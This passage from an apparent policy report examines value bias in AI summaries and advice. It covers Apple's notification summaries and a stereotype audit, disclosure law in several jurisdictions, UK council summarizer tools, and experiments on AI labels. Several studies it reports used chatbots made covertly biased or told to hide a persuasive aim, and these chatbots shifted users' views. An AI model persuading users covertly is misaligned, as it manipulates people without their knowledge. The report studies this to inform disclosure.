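| Asking the user | "What matters most to you here, and what would happen to you and the children if you left?" | She may be unsure, or unable to answer freely |

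Matching makes the most sense when the decision concerns a population. An insurer choosing one slogan for Shanghai cannot suit everyone there, so the most popular slogan is a reasonable choice. But advice that suits most Nigerians does not help the woman if it does not suit her.

Tests of how closely a model's answers match the public's can also reward bland answers. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average fit with the public, at 0.745, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale. A middle answer is never very far from anyone's, so it can score well without representing anyone's values. Advice could similarly score well by being so vague that nobody objects to it.

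Offering several views protects dissenters and minorities better than offering one, as long as their views are included. But a list that looks neutral can still favour one option. A model that describes leaving as "choosing yourself" and staying as "giving in to pressure" is in effect recommending leaving. The order of the options may also matter, as it did when models chose among the answers in CCD-Bench. And a woman in distress may find four moral outlooks less useful than a few practical steps that make sense under any of them, such as learning about custody law.

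The woman is the best available source on her own values, so the model should ask her. Its questions should be about her situation, because Yao and colleagues' results suggest that a general values questionnaire would predict little. For developers, users' ratings of past replies are a weaker source on values because they mostly reflect other qualities. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for preferring one reply in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

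Asking the user about her values has limits too. Her husband may be able to read the conversation. She may say that family comes first because she has never heard anyone say otherwise, and a model that repeated her answer as advice would add nothing. If she mentions violence, the model should deal with her safety before asking about her values.

For a personal decision like this one, a model should usually start by asking her what she thinks, then describe other views if she is unsure. Survey data can still help her anticipate how people might react, but the majority's opinion should not decide the outcome. For example, the model could tell her that many Nigerians disapprove of divorce and ask whether her own relatives do.

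No experiment described here compares the three approaches directly. Researchers could randomly assign Nigerians facing real but low-risk family decisions to receive one of the three kinds of reply. They could immediately ask participants whether the reply accurately reflected their situation and whether it left out any option they had considered, then ask some months later whether they still agreed with their decision. Researchers should report results separately for people whose views differ from the national majority, because an approach that suited most participants could still fail everyone in this group.

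## Apple's notification summaries and their warning

In the tests described so far, someone asked a model for a summary or advice. When iPhone owners turn on notification summaries, the phone condenses incoming alerts and messages on the lock screen without being asked each time. The known problems with these summaries are factual errors and social bias, not bias in cultural values. The summaries are relevant here because Apple warns some users that they may change a text's meaning.

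### The false headlines

Apple introduced the summaries in October 2024 as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and they reached the UK that December. Within days, an alert under the BBC's name read, "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

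The same alert accurately summarized stories about Syria and South Korea, so readers had no sign of which part to doubt. In November, an alert based on New York Times stories had included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, but nobody had arrested him.

Only a small icon distinguished a summary from the publisher's own words. In January 2025 Apple promised a clearer label, as heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reported. Critics said this was not enough, and later that month Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Reporters Without Borders, quoted in BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, wanted the summaries to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard that human headline writers don't meet either.

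Apple's iOS 18.3 update removed news summaries but kept summaries for other apps, including messages, and put them in italics. Apple also warned people who turned summaries on that the feature was a beta, or unfinished version, and could make errors, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025).

### The return in iOS 26

Apple restored news summaries in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and released them to the public that September. Users who turn them on see a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Miller reports in *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* that users can also report a bad summary to Apple. The same screen offers summaries for two other categories, "Communication & Social" and "All Other Apps", but AppleInsider found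 the warning only on the news category.

Each summarized news alert also has a footer reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* found no explicit warnings beyond the one on the setup screen.

Reviewers found the summaries improved but disagreed about whether they were good enough. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* describes previously noticing about one wrong summary a week but not recalling any in iOS 26. TechRadar's *I’ve disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* says the feature still isn't ready. In the test version, the phone condensed five stories into "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* points out that each part is true but the whole makes little sense. The model works only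 from the alert, which is already short, and cannot open the article.

The feature is still available in iOS 27, the current version in late 2026. Apple tells users in the *iPhone User Guide* that they can scan summaries for key details, and the page about the feature contains no caution about errors. It is unclear from the guide whether the red warning still appears during setup.

The models have changed too. In June 2026 Apple announced a new generation built with Google. Human graders preferred the new small on-device model's answers on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%. Apple gave no figures for bias in summaries, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the problems described below have become less common.

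### AI Forensics' audit

The 9to5Mac writer could notice a false headline, but some distortions don't look like errors. In February 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics published *On-Device Foundational Biases*, an audit that checked summaries from the earlier on-device model for social bias.

The researchers built an app with the Foundation Models framework, a set of developer tools that Apple (2025) describes as giving direct access to the on-device model at the core of Apple Intelligence. But Apple has said that it fine-tunes its models for particular tasks, including summarizing notifications, and an outside app may not get that fine-tuned version. The audit therefore tested the phone's underlying model, whose summaries might differ from those on the lock screen.

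The table combines AI Forensics' own figures with details from The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*.

| Test | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 200 invented news stories, each in four versions (8,000 summaries) | Summaries mentioned it for 53% of white, 64% of Black, 86% of Hispanic and 89% of Asian protagonists |
| First names | 200 real BBC headlines | Summaries kept 80% of women's and 69% of men's |
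| Ambiguous pronouns | More than 70,000 invented scenarios about two professions | 77% of summaries chose a person, and 67% of those choices followed a gender stereotype |
| Other social traits | 900 invented scenarios | 15% of summaries invented an association, and 72% of those followed a stereotype |

The Decoder and AppleInsider both say the audit covered more than 10,000 summaries, a figure that fits the ethnicity test but is far too small for the pronoun test. AppleInsider also reports the 67% as the share of cases in which the model assumed a doctor was a man, but the figure covers all the professions in the pronoun test.

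### Ethnicity and the default person

Like Rickman's test on care notes, the ethnicity test is a swap test. Only the protagonist's stated ethnicity changed between versions of a story. The model summarized each version ten times, so the 8,000 summaries are not independent. But even if the sample size is taken as 200, the number of stories, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10 percentage points. The gaps from the figure for white protagonists range from 11 to 36 points.

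If one story begins "A white man won the county chess title" and another "An Asian man won the county chess title", the summaries might read "Man wins county chess title" and "Asian man wins county chess title". Both are accurate, and neither would make a reader suspicious. The bias appears only across many summaries, which mention ethnicity less often for white people than for others.

AI Forensics interprets this as treating white people as the default. The model may have learned the habit from news and other writing that mentions ethnicity mainly when a person is not white. In a short summary, it may drop "white" as less distinctive than other details. AppleInsider goes further and says the model usually assumes a person is white. The test can't show what the model assumes when ethnicity is missing, because every story stated the protagonist's ethnicity. It measured only which details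 the model left out.

Researchers have seen a similar default with gender. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) gives an example in which BART, one of the older models in Rickman's study, summarized two versions of a story about an executive. BART mentioned gender only for the woman and invented the claim that she was the company's first female executive.

The result for first names is less certain. Using a surname alone can suggest higher status, so keeping women's first names more often could make them seem less important. But if each headline appeared only with its real subject, fame might explain some of the gap, since many of the politicians and athletes known by surname are men. With 100 headlines for each sex, chance alone could also produce an 11-point gap.

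### Guesses about who did what

An invented message shows how the pronoun test works: "The surgeon spoke to the nurse before she left." "She" could be either person, but a summary that reads "Nurse left after speaking to surgeon" states as fact that it was the nurse.

Of every 100 summaries in the test, about 23 kept the ambiguity, 52 resolved it in line with a stereotype and 25 resolved it against one. The combined 77% that resolved it therefore mostly measures overconfidence, while the gap between 52 and 25 measures gender bias. The Decoder reports that the model's choices closely followed the share of women in each American profession. In the United States, its guesses might therefore usually be right, but its mistakes would mostly affect people such as female surgeons and male nurses.

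Two researchers at Apple knew of this problem. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023), they and a co-author found that models ignored such ambiguities 95% of the time but recognized them when asked directly.

The last test covered eight other characteristics, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. In one scenario, one of two clients has tested positive, but it is unclear which. The model's summary attributed the result to the gay client. In another scenario, the summary identified a panelist of short stature as the one unfamiliar with the topic. These are factual errors as well as stereotypes, and a person who acted on them could do harm.

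If each scenario produced one summary, 15% is about 135 invented associations, or roughly 17 for each characteristic. These are enough to show an overall tendency towards stereotypes but too few to show which groups the model treats worst.

AI Forensics ran the same scenarios on Gemma3-1B, a Google model a third the size of Apple's. Gemma invented associations 6% of the time, and 59% of those were stereotypical. Stereotyped inventions therefore appeared in about 3.5% of its summaries, compared with 10.8% of Apple's. This shows that a small model doesn't have to make these errors as often as Apple's does, but Gemma isn't necessarily the better summarizer. A model that copied every message word for word would score 0%, so a fair comparison would also report how much each model shortened the text.

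### Social bias and cultural values

These tests show which people the model labels and to whom it attributes a job, an illness or a failing, but none of them measures cultural values. A summary that calls one man "Asian" and another just "man" contains no view on what grown children owe their parents. The two kinds of bias may have a common source, since a model trained on text from one country may learn both that country's idea of a typical nurse and its views on family duty. But a model could have either bias without the other.

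*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), a study of Apple's cloud system, comes closer to measuring values. Its researchers gave Apple's AI a moral foundations test, which measures how much weight a respondent gives to concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Care and fairness ranked highest in its answers, which were otherwise fairly balanced. The researchers call this non-ideological, although psychologists have found that American liberals also tend to put care and fairness first. Like the positions on the cultural map, these answers don't show what happens to the values in a text when the model summarizes it.

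Researchers could test that with AI Forensics' method. Suppose a father writes, "The family expects you on Sunday because your grandmother is ill. You can bring your work if you must." A summary that read "You can work on Sunday while visiting your grandmother" would omit the family's expectation and make the permission to work the main point. Researchers could pair this message with one that puts the job first and compare the error rates, as in the test proposed earlier for gun laws.

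### Would real messages produce the same errors?

AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are "synthetic constructions" and "not naturalistic notifications". AppleInsider considers the ambiguous pronouns the audit's biggest flaw, because real messages may not contain them. People also usually know who is writing to them and who the message is about, so they may spot a wrong guess in the summary.

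The objection is sound if someone reads the 77% as the error rate on an ordinary phone. If one message in 1,000 contains such an ambiguity, a person who receives 50 summaries a day would see about 14 wrongly settled pronouns a year, perhaps nine of them stereotyped. That is a minor problem for one person, but Apple Intelligence runs on hundreds of millions of devices.

The objection also partly applies to the ethnicity test, because real news stories seldom call someone white unless it matters to the story, and a summary might be more likely to keep the word when it does. Volunteers could provide better evidence by running an audit app on their own notifications and sharing only the counts, so nobody else would need to read their messages.

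Neither The Decoder nor AppleInsider reports any response from Apple to the audit. In its June 2026 announcement, Apple says in general terms that it works to avoid "perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases". AI Forensics argues that the audited model is large enough to count as general-purpose AI under EU law, which imposes duties on providers of such models.

### What the warning tells users

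The red warning is better than the earlier notice about possible errors because it says that shortening a headline can change its meaning. It also tells users what to do, and the advice works for a headline like the one about Mangione, since anyone who opens the article will learn that he is alive.

Checking doesn't work as well for the biases in the audit. A reader who opened the story about the Asian chess champion would find that he is indeed Asian. To discover the pattern, the reader would have to compare many summaries with their sources and record whose ethnicity the model dropped. Opening a message with an ambiguous pronoun would reveal the ambiguity, but a summary that shows no doubt gives the reader no reason to open it. Checking every summary would also defeat the purpose of the feature, which is to save people from reading every alert.

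The warning's phrase "may change the meaning" suggests random errors, but the errors found in the audit tended to follow stereotypes. A user who expects random errors has no reason to be more careful with a summary about a disabled colleague than with one about a train delay. The warning also doesn't mention the subjects most at risk, such as ethnicity, occupation and health.

The warning also leaves out how often summaries go wrong. This omission is easier to defend, because nobody has published an error rate for real notifications, and putting the audit's 77% on a setup screen would mislead users badly. Apple invites complaints, but when the BBC made its own, Apple had not said how many it had received. Complaints would be a poor measure of the error rate anyway, because users report only the errors they notice.

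The most obvious gap in the iOS 26 warning was that it did not cover personal and work messages, although AI Forensics argues that the same distortions occur there. It covered news and entertainment apps, where publishers had complained. News readers can often compare a summary with another outlet's report, but someone who receives a private message can check the summary only against the message itself.

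## What the law requires users to be told

Apple warns iPhone owners that its news summaries may change a headline's meaning, but does not say in which direction. The EU, the United States, China and the UK all have rules on what suppliers or users of language models must disclose. As of December 2026, none expressly requires anyone to tell a user, or a person affected by a decision, that a model's summaries or recommendations favour certain cultural values.

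### When a summarizer is high-risk in the EU

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can fall into this category if its use is listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets essential public benefits, examining asylum claims or helping judges to interpret facts and law. The list does not cover a chatbot that advises someone on a marriage or an insurer on a slogan.

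The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's classification depends on the use its supplier intends. If a supplier presents a general chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. An organisation that turns a general tool to a high-risk use can take on the supplier's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

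A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people by automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their health or behaviour. Suppliers judge for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document their reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. The authorities can later overrule and fine them.

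The European Commission gives several examples close to the tools in this report.

| Tool | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Summarizes medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits | Exempt, if the official must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Transcribes and summarizes a conversation with someone applying for benefits | Exempt, if the official was present and can check the summary |
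| Writes neutral summaries of asylum interviews | Exempt, if it adds nothing, suggests no next steps, and doesn't assess credibility or apply the law |
| Sorts an asylum file into fixed categories | Exempt, if it doesn't rank or omit anything |
| Answers an official's legal questions about one person's care benefits | High-risk |
| Decides who has priority for home-care hours | High-risk |

These examples are hard to reconcile. The file sorter loses its exemption if it omits a single item, and elsewhere the draft calls labelling material "useful" or "less useful" a value judgement that goes beyond a procedural task. But every summary omits most of its source, and choosing what to keep is a judgement about what is useful. The Commission's answer is that the summary must be neutral or checked by a person. The draft does not explain how a supplier would show that its summaries are neutral.

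In the earlier example, the asylum applicant's uncles felt bound to restore the family's honour, but the summary recorded only that he left home to avoid an arranged marriage. The summary adds nothing to his account and does not assess his credibility, so the tool seems to meet the conditions for exemption. He could still lose his claim because of the omission. Under the Act, an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision, so a lawyer could argue that a tool that regularly dropped such details should be high-risk. The lawyer would need test results to make that argument, but no rule requires the supplier of an exempt tool to produce them.

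### The EU's duties and dates

Most high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. This amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 are covered only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

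| Duty in the AI Act | Who gets the information | What they learn | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Organisations using a high-risk system | Its purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice of use (Article 26) | People about whom an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions | That the system is in use | 2 December 2027 |
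| Explanation (Article 86) | People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In practice, 2 December 2027 |
| Notice of AI (Article 50) | People interacting directly with an AI system | That it is an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of generated content (Article 50) | Anyone with software that detects the mark | That a machine generated the text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |

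The right to an explanation applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems for Annex III start in December 2027. The Omnibus does not explicitly postpone the right itself.

The instructions for use come closest to a disclosure about values. Suppliers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and EU law protects religion and belief in some settings. If tests showed that a summarizer kept practical reasons for refusing a male carer but dropped religious ones, the supplier would have good reason to treat this as a known risk and describe it in the instructions. A general bias toward independence over family duty would be harder to fit into the Act's categories, because it doesn't obviously harm people with a protected characteristic. Either way, the instructions go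 to the council or agency, which has no duty to pass them on to the person the file is about.

Suppliers of exempt tools have no duty to check them for bias. The European Parliament and Council now allow suppliers and users of any AI system to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias. A supplier could therefore run a swap test like Rickman's on care notes, but the same article explicitly creates no obligation to do so. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not a system is high-risk, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

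The law firm Cobalt points out that the Article 50 duties already apply, because the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules but not these duties. They require that people be told a machine is involved, but not how it behaves. The marking duty has an exception for systems that do not substantially alter the text they receive or its meaning. A supplier of summaries might try to rely on this exception by claiming that its summaries preserve the source's meaning. If the claim were wrong, readers would get summaries that changed the meaning, with no mark to show that a machine produced them.

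### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. People subject to such a decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, and can usually ask for a person to review the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

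A person who was refused care could try the same argument about a summary that an official barely checked. The argument would be harder to win, because a credit score is an assessment of a person, while a summary is supposed to be a record of what the person said. If the official read the file, Article 22 would not apply.

The ordinary right of access is more useful here. A person can ask for a copy of their own data, including an interview transcript and its summary, and compare the two. The comparison can show a change of emphasis in their own case, but not a pattern across thousands of summaries. The GDPR also lets people correct inaccurate data, but an official might reply that every sentence in the summary is accurate, as was true of the reversed version of the village council's statement.

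The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR, with similar rights of access and correction. In the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Parliament rewrote the rules on automated decisions so that they depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved. People subject to a significant decision made without such involvement can contest it and ask for a human to intervene. A social worker who edits a draft summary and then makes the decision would normally count as meaningfully involved.

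### Neutrality in American federal contracts

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers the language models that federal agencies buy, but not private use. That December the budget director, Russell Vought, used *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) to tell agencies how to apply it.

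The order's "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its "ideological neutrality" principle requires a model not to manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

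In these four jurisdictions, that last phrase comes closest to requiring that users be able to see a model's values. A developer who deliberately made a model favour family duty could arguably comply by making this clear to users. However, the rule covers only intentional judgments, so a developer whose model acquired its values from ordinary instruction data, as in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, would have nothing to disclose.

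Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

Agencies may also ask for more, such as the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, the kinds of output its filters block, any changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results of bias tests. The memorandum's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics. Under the memorandum, vendors have to supply bias results only if an agency asks for them, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that vendors must measure and disclose political bias.

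All these documents go to the agency. Vought does not require agencies to publish them or show them to people affected by a decision. He suggests that agencies may want more documents for public-facing models, but the public would not receive those either. The rules exempt national security systems, and agencies do not have to apply them to models obtained under free, open-source licences. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

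Hickok (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts immediately, but they need only change existing ones "to the extent practicable", and no later than before extending them.

A more basic criticism is that the order itself favors some values over others. Its only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and it names no conservative equivalent. Vought's memorandum restates the principle without the example. Supporters can point out that the principle, as written, applies to partisan judgments of any kind. But a vendor that wants federal contracts would probably test for DEI first, because the order singles it out.

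The order also assumes that an output can be neutral, which is more reasonable for a summary than for a recommendation. Vought suggests that for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. But if an official asks a model whether a programme should pay relatives to care for their parents or fund places in care homes, choosing either option will favour some values over others. A test built from pairs of political prompts might not detect this, because views on family duty don't always follow party lines.

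### Official values in China

China's main rule for generative AI is a set of interim measures that took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such services to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| The nation | Prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony |
| Society | Freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law |
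| The individual | Patriotism, dedication, integrity, friendship |

The same article bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image, and requires steps to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and sex. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that uses a model only internally, for example to sort its own reports.

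Here the law requires a model to favor certain values, and users can learn which ones by reading it. Providers must also disclose the intended users and uses of their service. But they have no specific duty to tell a user that a particular summary omitted something, or changed its emphasis, to comply with Article 4. Someone reading a summary of a foreign speech could not tell whether a criticism of China was left out because it was too minor or because the provider could not allow it.

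The list does little to predict what a model will recommend in a family dilemma, because it includes both freedom and harmony. An adviser could cite freedom to support taking a job abroad, or harmony to support staying with a sick mother. The bans on political content are much more specific. The rule is therefore more likely to explain why Chinese services give favourable answers about China's leaders than why Lu and colleagues found family-centred slogans. It cannot fully explain either, because American models, which are not designed to meet Chinese law, showed similar shifts when researchers prompted them in Chinese.

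The Chinese and American rules both set out a government's view of which values a model may express. The Chinese rules reach much further, because they bar Chinese companies from offering the public a model that rejects the official values, while American companies can still sell private customers a model with any political slant.

### The UK's register of algorithms

The UK publishes records of individual algorithmic tools in a register called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The government's guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Central government departments have had to use the register since February 2024. It is only recommended for councils and other public bodies, according to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*.

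One entry, the Department for Business and Trade's *Business Growth Service AI Summariser*, describes the software, data and tests in detail without mentioning a tilt. The department built the tool with a Claude model from Anthropic to summarize grants, loans and other funding for business owners. On a random sample of 100 responses, the tool invented no links, and its summaries scored above 0.8 for similarity of meaning to their sources. The department also reports high word overlap, but the reversed summary of the village council's statement would score high on that measure too.

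The entry also mentions, as an ordinary feature, that the summaries are written to show how each funding option could benefit the user's business. A loan summary framed this favourably may give less prominence to the interest rate or the risk of default than a neutral one would. The section on risks doesn't discuss this. The only unfair outcome it lists is that the tool might miss a better option because it asks users too few questions.

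DBT also says that the tool's output informs no decisions, apparently because officials do not use it to award money. But business owners use it to decide which funding to pursue, so it counts as decision support in this report. A register that covers only official decisions can leave out the decisions people make for themselves.

### A care summary in Newcastle

Newcastle City Council's entry *Magic Notes*, published in December 2025, describes a tool closer to the one Rickman studied. Social workers record conversations with people who need care. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and an OpenAI language model drafts a summary. The social worker must check the draft against the transcript before pasting it into the person's file, where it informs care planning and assessments. The contract covers up to 6,000 hours of conversation a year.

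Suppose an older woman tells her social worker, "My daughter looks after me, as a daughter should. I would let a carer come at night so that she can sleep." The model's draft reads, "Open to a paid carer. Daughter currently provides support." The social worker finds no mistake and approves it. A manager who reads the note could easily conclude that the daughter is filling in until the council sends someone, and offer daytime care that the woman never wanted.

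The woman could learn from the register which companies' models the council uses, that a person reviews the output and that she can refuse the tool without losing care. She would also find a warning that errors could misrepresent people, particularly those with strong accents or unusual ways of speaking. The council responds to this risk by saying that the supplier, Beam, reports 98% accuracy in transcription, that the council has tested its templates and that staff check every output. The accuracy figure is for transcripts, and hers was perfect. The entry gives no error rate for summaries and no comparison between groups. The council completed a data protection assessment but has not published it online.

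Newcastle published all this voluntarily. Other councils that use Magic Notes have their own notices, so the woman's choices would depend on where she lived. Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy and Magic Notes* requires explicit consent before recording. Harrow Council's *Magic Notes Privacy Notice* (2025) allows objections but does not rely on consent. If someone objects partway through a recording, Harrow keeps what it has already recorded, while Newcastle deletes it.

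Only Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* comes close to explaining how a tool selects what to include in a summary. It tells residents that built-in prompts, agreed with the council, extract the relevant parts of a conversation. These prompts help determine whether the phrase "as a daughter should" counts as relevant.

If Newcastle were in the EU, the tool would fall under Annex III, because its summaries help determine who gets care. Under the draft guidelines, it would probably be exempt from high-risk status, since the social worker is present and checks the summary. Camden's version also produces a list of actions. If the list only records what people agreed, the exemption could still apply, but if the tool itself proposed services, it would be recommending them and would probably be high-risk.

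The EU database would list an exempt tool's supplier, purpose and claimed exemption. The original Act also required a short summary of the grounds, but the Omnibus removed that requirement. The supplier must still write down its full reasoning, and the authorities can request it, but the woman cannot.

| Would the woman learn... | UK, Newcastle | EU, exempt tool | EU, high-risk tool |
|---|---|---|---|
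| that AI summarized her words? | Yes | Probably, from a privacy notice | Yes |
| that a social worker checked the summary? | Yes | Not necessarily | Probably, if she asked for an explanation of a harmful decision |
| how often summaries are wrong? | No | No | No, though the council would get accuracy figures |
| whether they treat men and women differently? | No | No | No, though the council might |
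| which values they tend to favour? | No | No | No |
| what her own transcript and summary contain? | On request | On request | On request |

Her best chance of noticing that the duty is missing from the summary is therefore to ask for both the transcript and the summary and compare them. She would have to ask soon, because Beam deletes its copy of the transcript after at most 120 days and Newcastle keeps the summary as its official record. If the council's offer of care arrives five months after the conversation, there may be no record left of the words "as a daughter should".

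## What a disclosure about values should contain

None of these laws requires a notice about a model's values. Such a notice would be worth requiring if it led people to act differently, for example by opening the source document or buying another tool. Researchers have tested notices mainly on political persuasion, not cultural values, and have measured opinions more often than decisions.

### Do labels and warnings work?

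The simplest notice is a label identifying a text as AI-written, and it does little to make the text less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an AI model had written it and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Support rose by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that rise by 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although nearly 95% of the people who saw the label believed it.

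AI labels can lower trust without changing much else. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income. Those who saw an AI label thought the article was less accurate, but the label's broader effects were limited. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) studied gender bias rather than cultural bias. It found that telling Spanish speakers that some of the statements came from AI did not change how much they agreed with the statements.

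A notice works better when it contains something people don't already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for that policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label modelled on the EU's. It rose by only 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue and an order to hide its aim. At least 98% of people in every group realized they were talking to an AI, so the label added nothing they didn't know. The experiment can't show which part of the longer notice made the difference.

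Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that even a general warning helped. The warning said that someone can instruct a model to persuade and that a model may emphasize one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% and did not significantly lower their trust in AI. That percentage depends on how the results are combined. The pooled reduction was about 2 points, against an average change of 8.4 points without a warning, which is closer to a quarter than a half.

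Some people in the second experiment also learned which position the model's output would support, for example that the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. This extra detail made no detectable difference. The general warning reduced the change in views by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5. Both estimates are imprecise, so knowing the position might still help a little.

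Neither experiment shows clearly whether a notice changes decisions. Orchinik and Rand asked people in their first experiment which of two housing charities should receive $100, but they averaged the answer with those to four questions about attitudes.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to a real decision but did not test a warning. They asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor dividing money among four services. Each person discussed the budget with a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had secretly made liberal, conservative or neutral. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5.

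About 54% of the people who talked to a biased version noticed the bias, and the researchers found no significant evidence that noticing it protected them. This doesn't prove that a warning would fail, because the researchers did not choose at random who noticed. The people the model pushed hardest may have been the most likely to notice. The three versions used similar persuasion techniques but different framing, which is the finding most relevant to summaries. The conservative version emphasized safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasized equity and people in need.

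PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes an experiment in which biased AI writing suggestions changed writers' attitudes. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the change.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 669 people wrote a paragraph giving a political opinion and then edited an AI version of it. Some first had to acknowledge a pop-up, such as one warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Most writers in an earlier study had said they would not want AI to do this to their opinions. Yet the pop-ups had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text (23% of the time without a pop-up) or preferred it to their own (58%). The writers may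 have accepted the distortion in return for clearer prose.

A summarization tool is more like a writing assistant than a campaign chatbot, because it isn't instructed to persuade and its readers want to save time. A notice on a summary may therefore be less effective than the warnings that have worked against persuasion.

The bias may also matter less in daily life than in an experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against users' views on basic income whenever the conversation allowed. After eight weeks, it had shifted their views only about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did. But an average can hide opposite reactions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that arguments based on values changed some people's attitudes but hardened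 the views of others who did not share those values.

### What developers already publish

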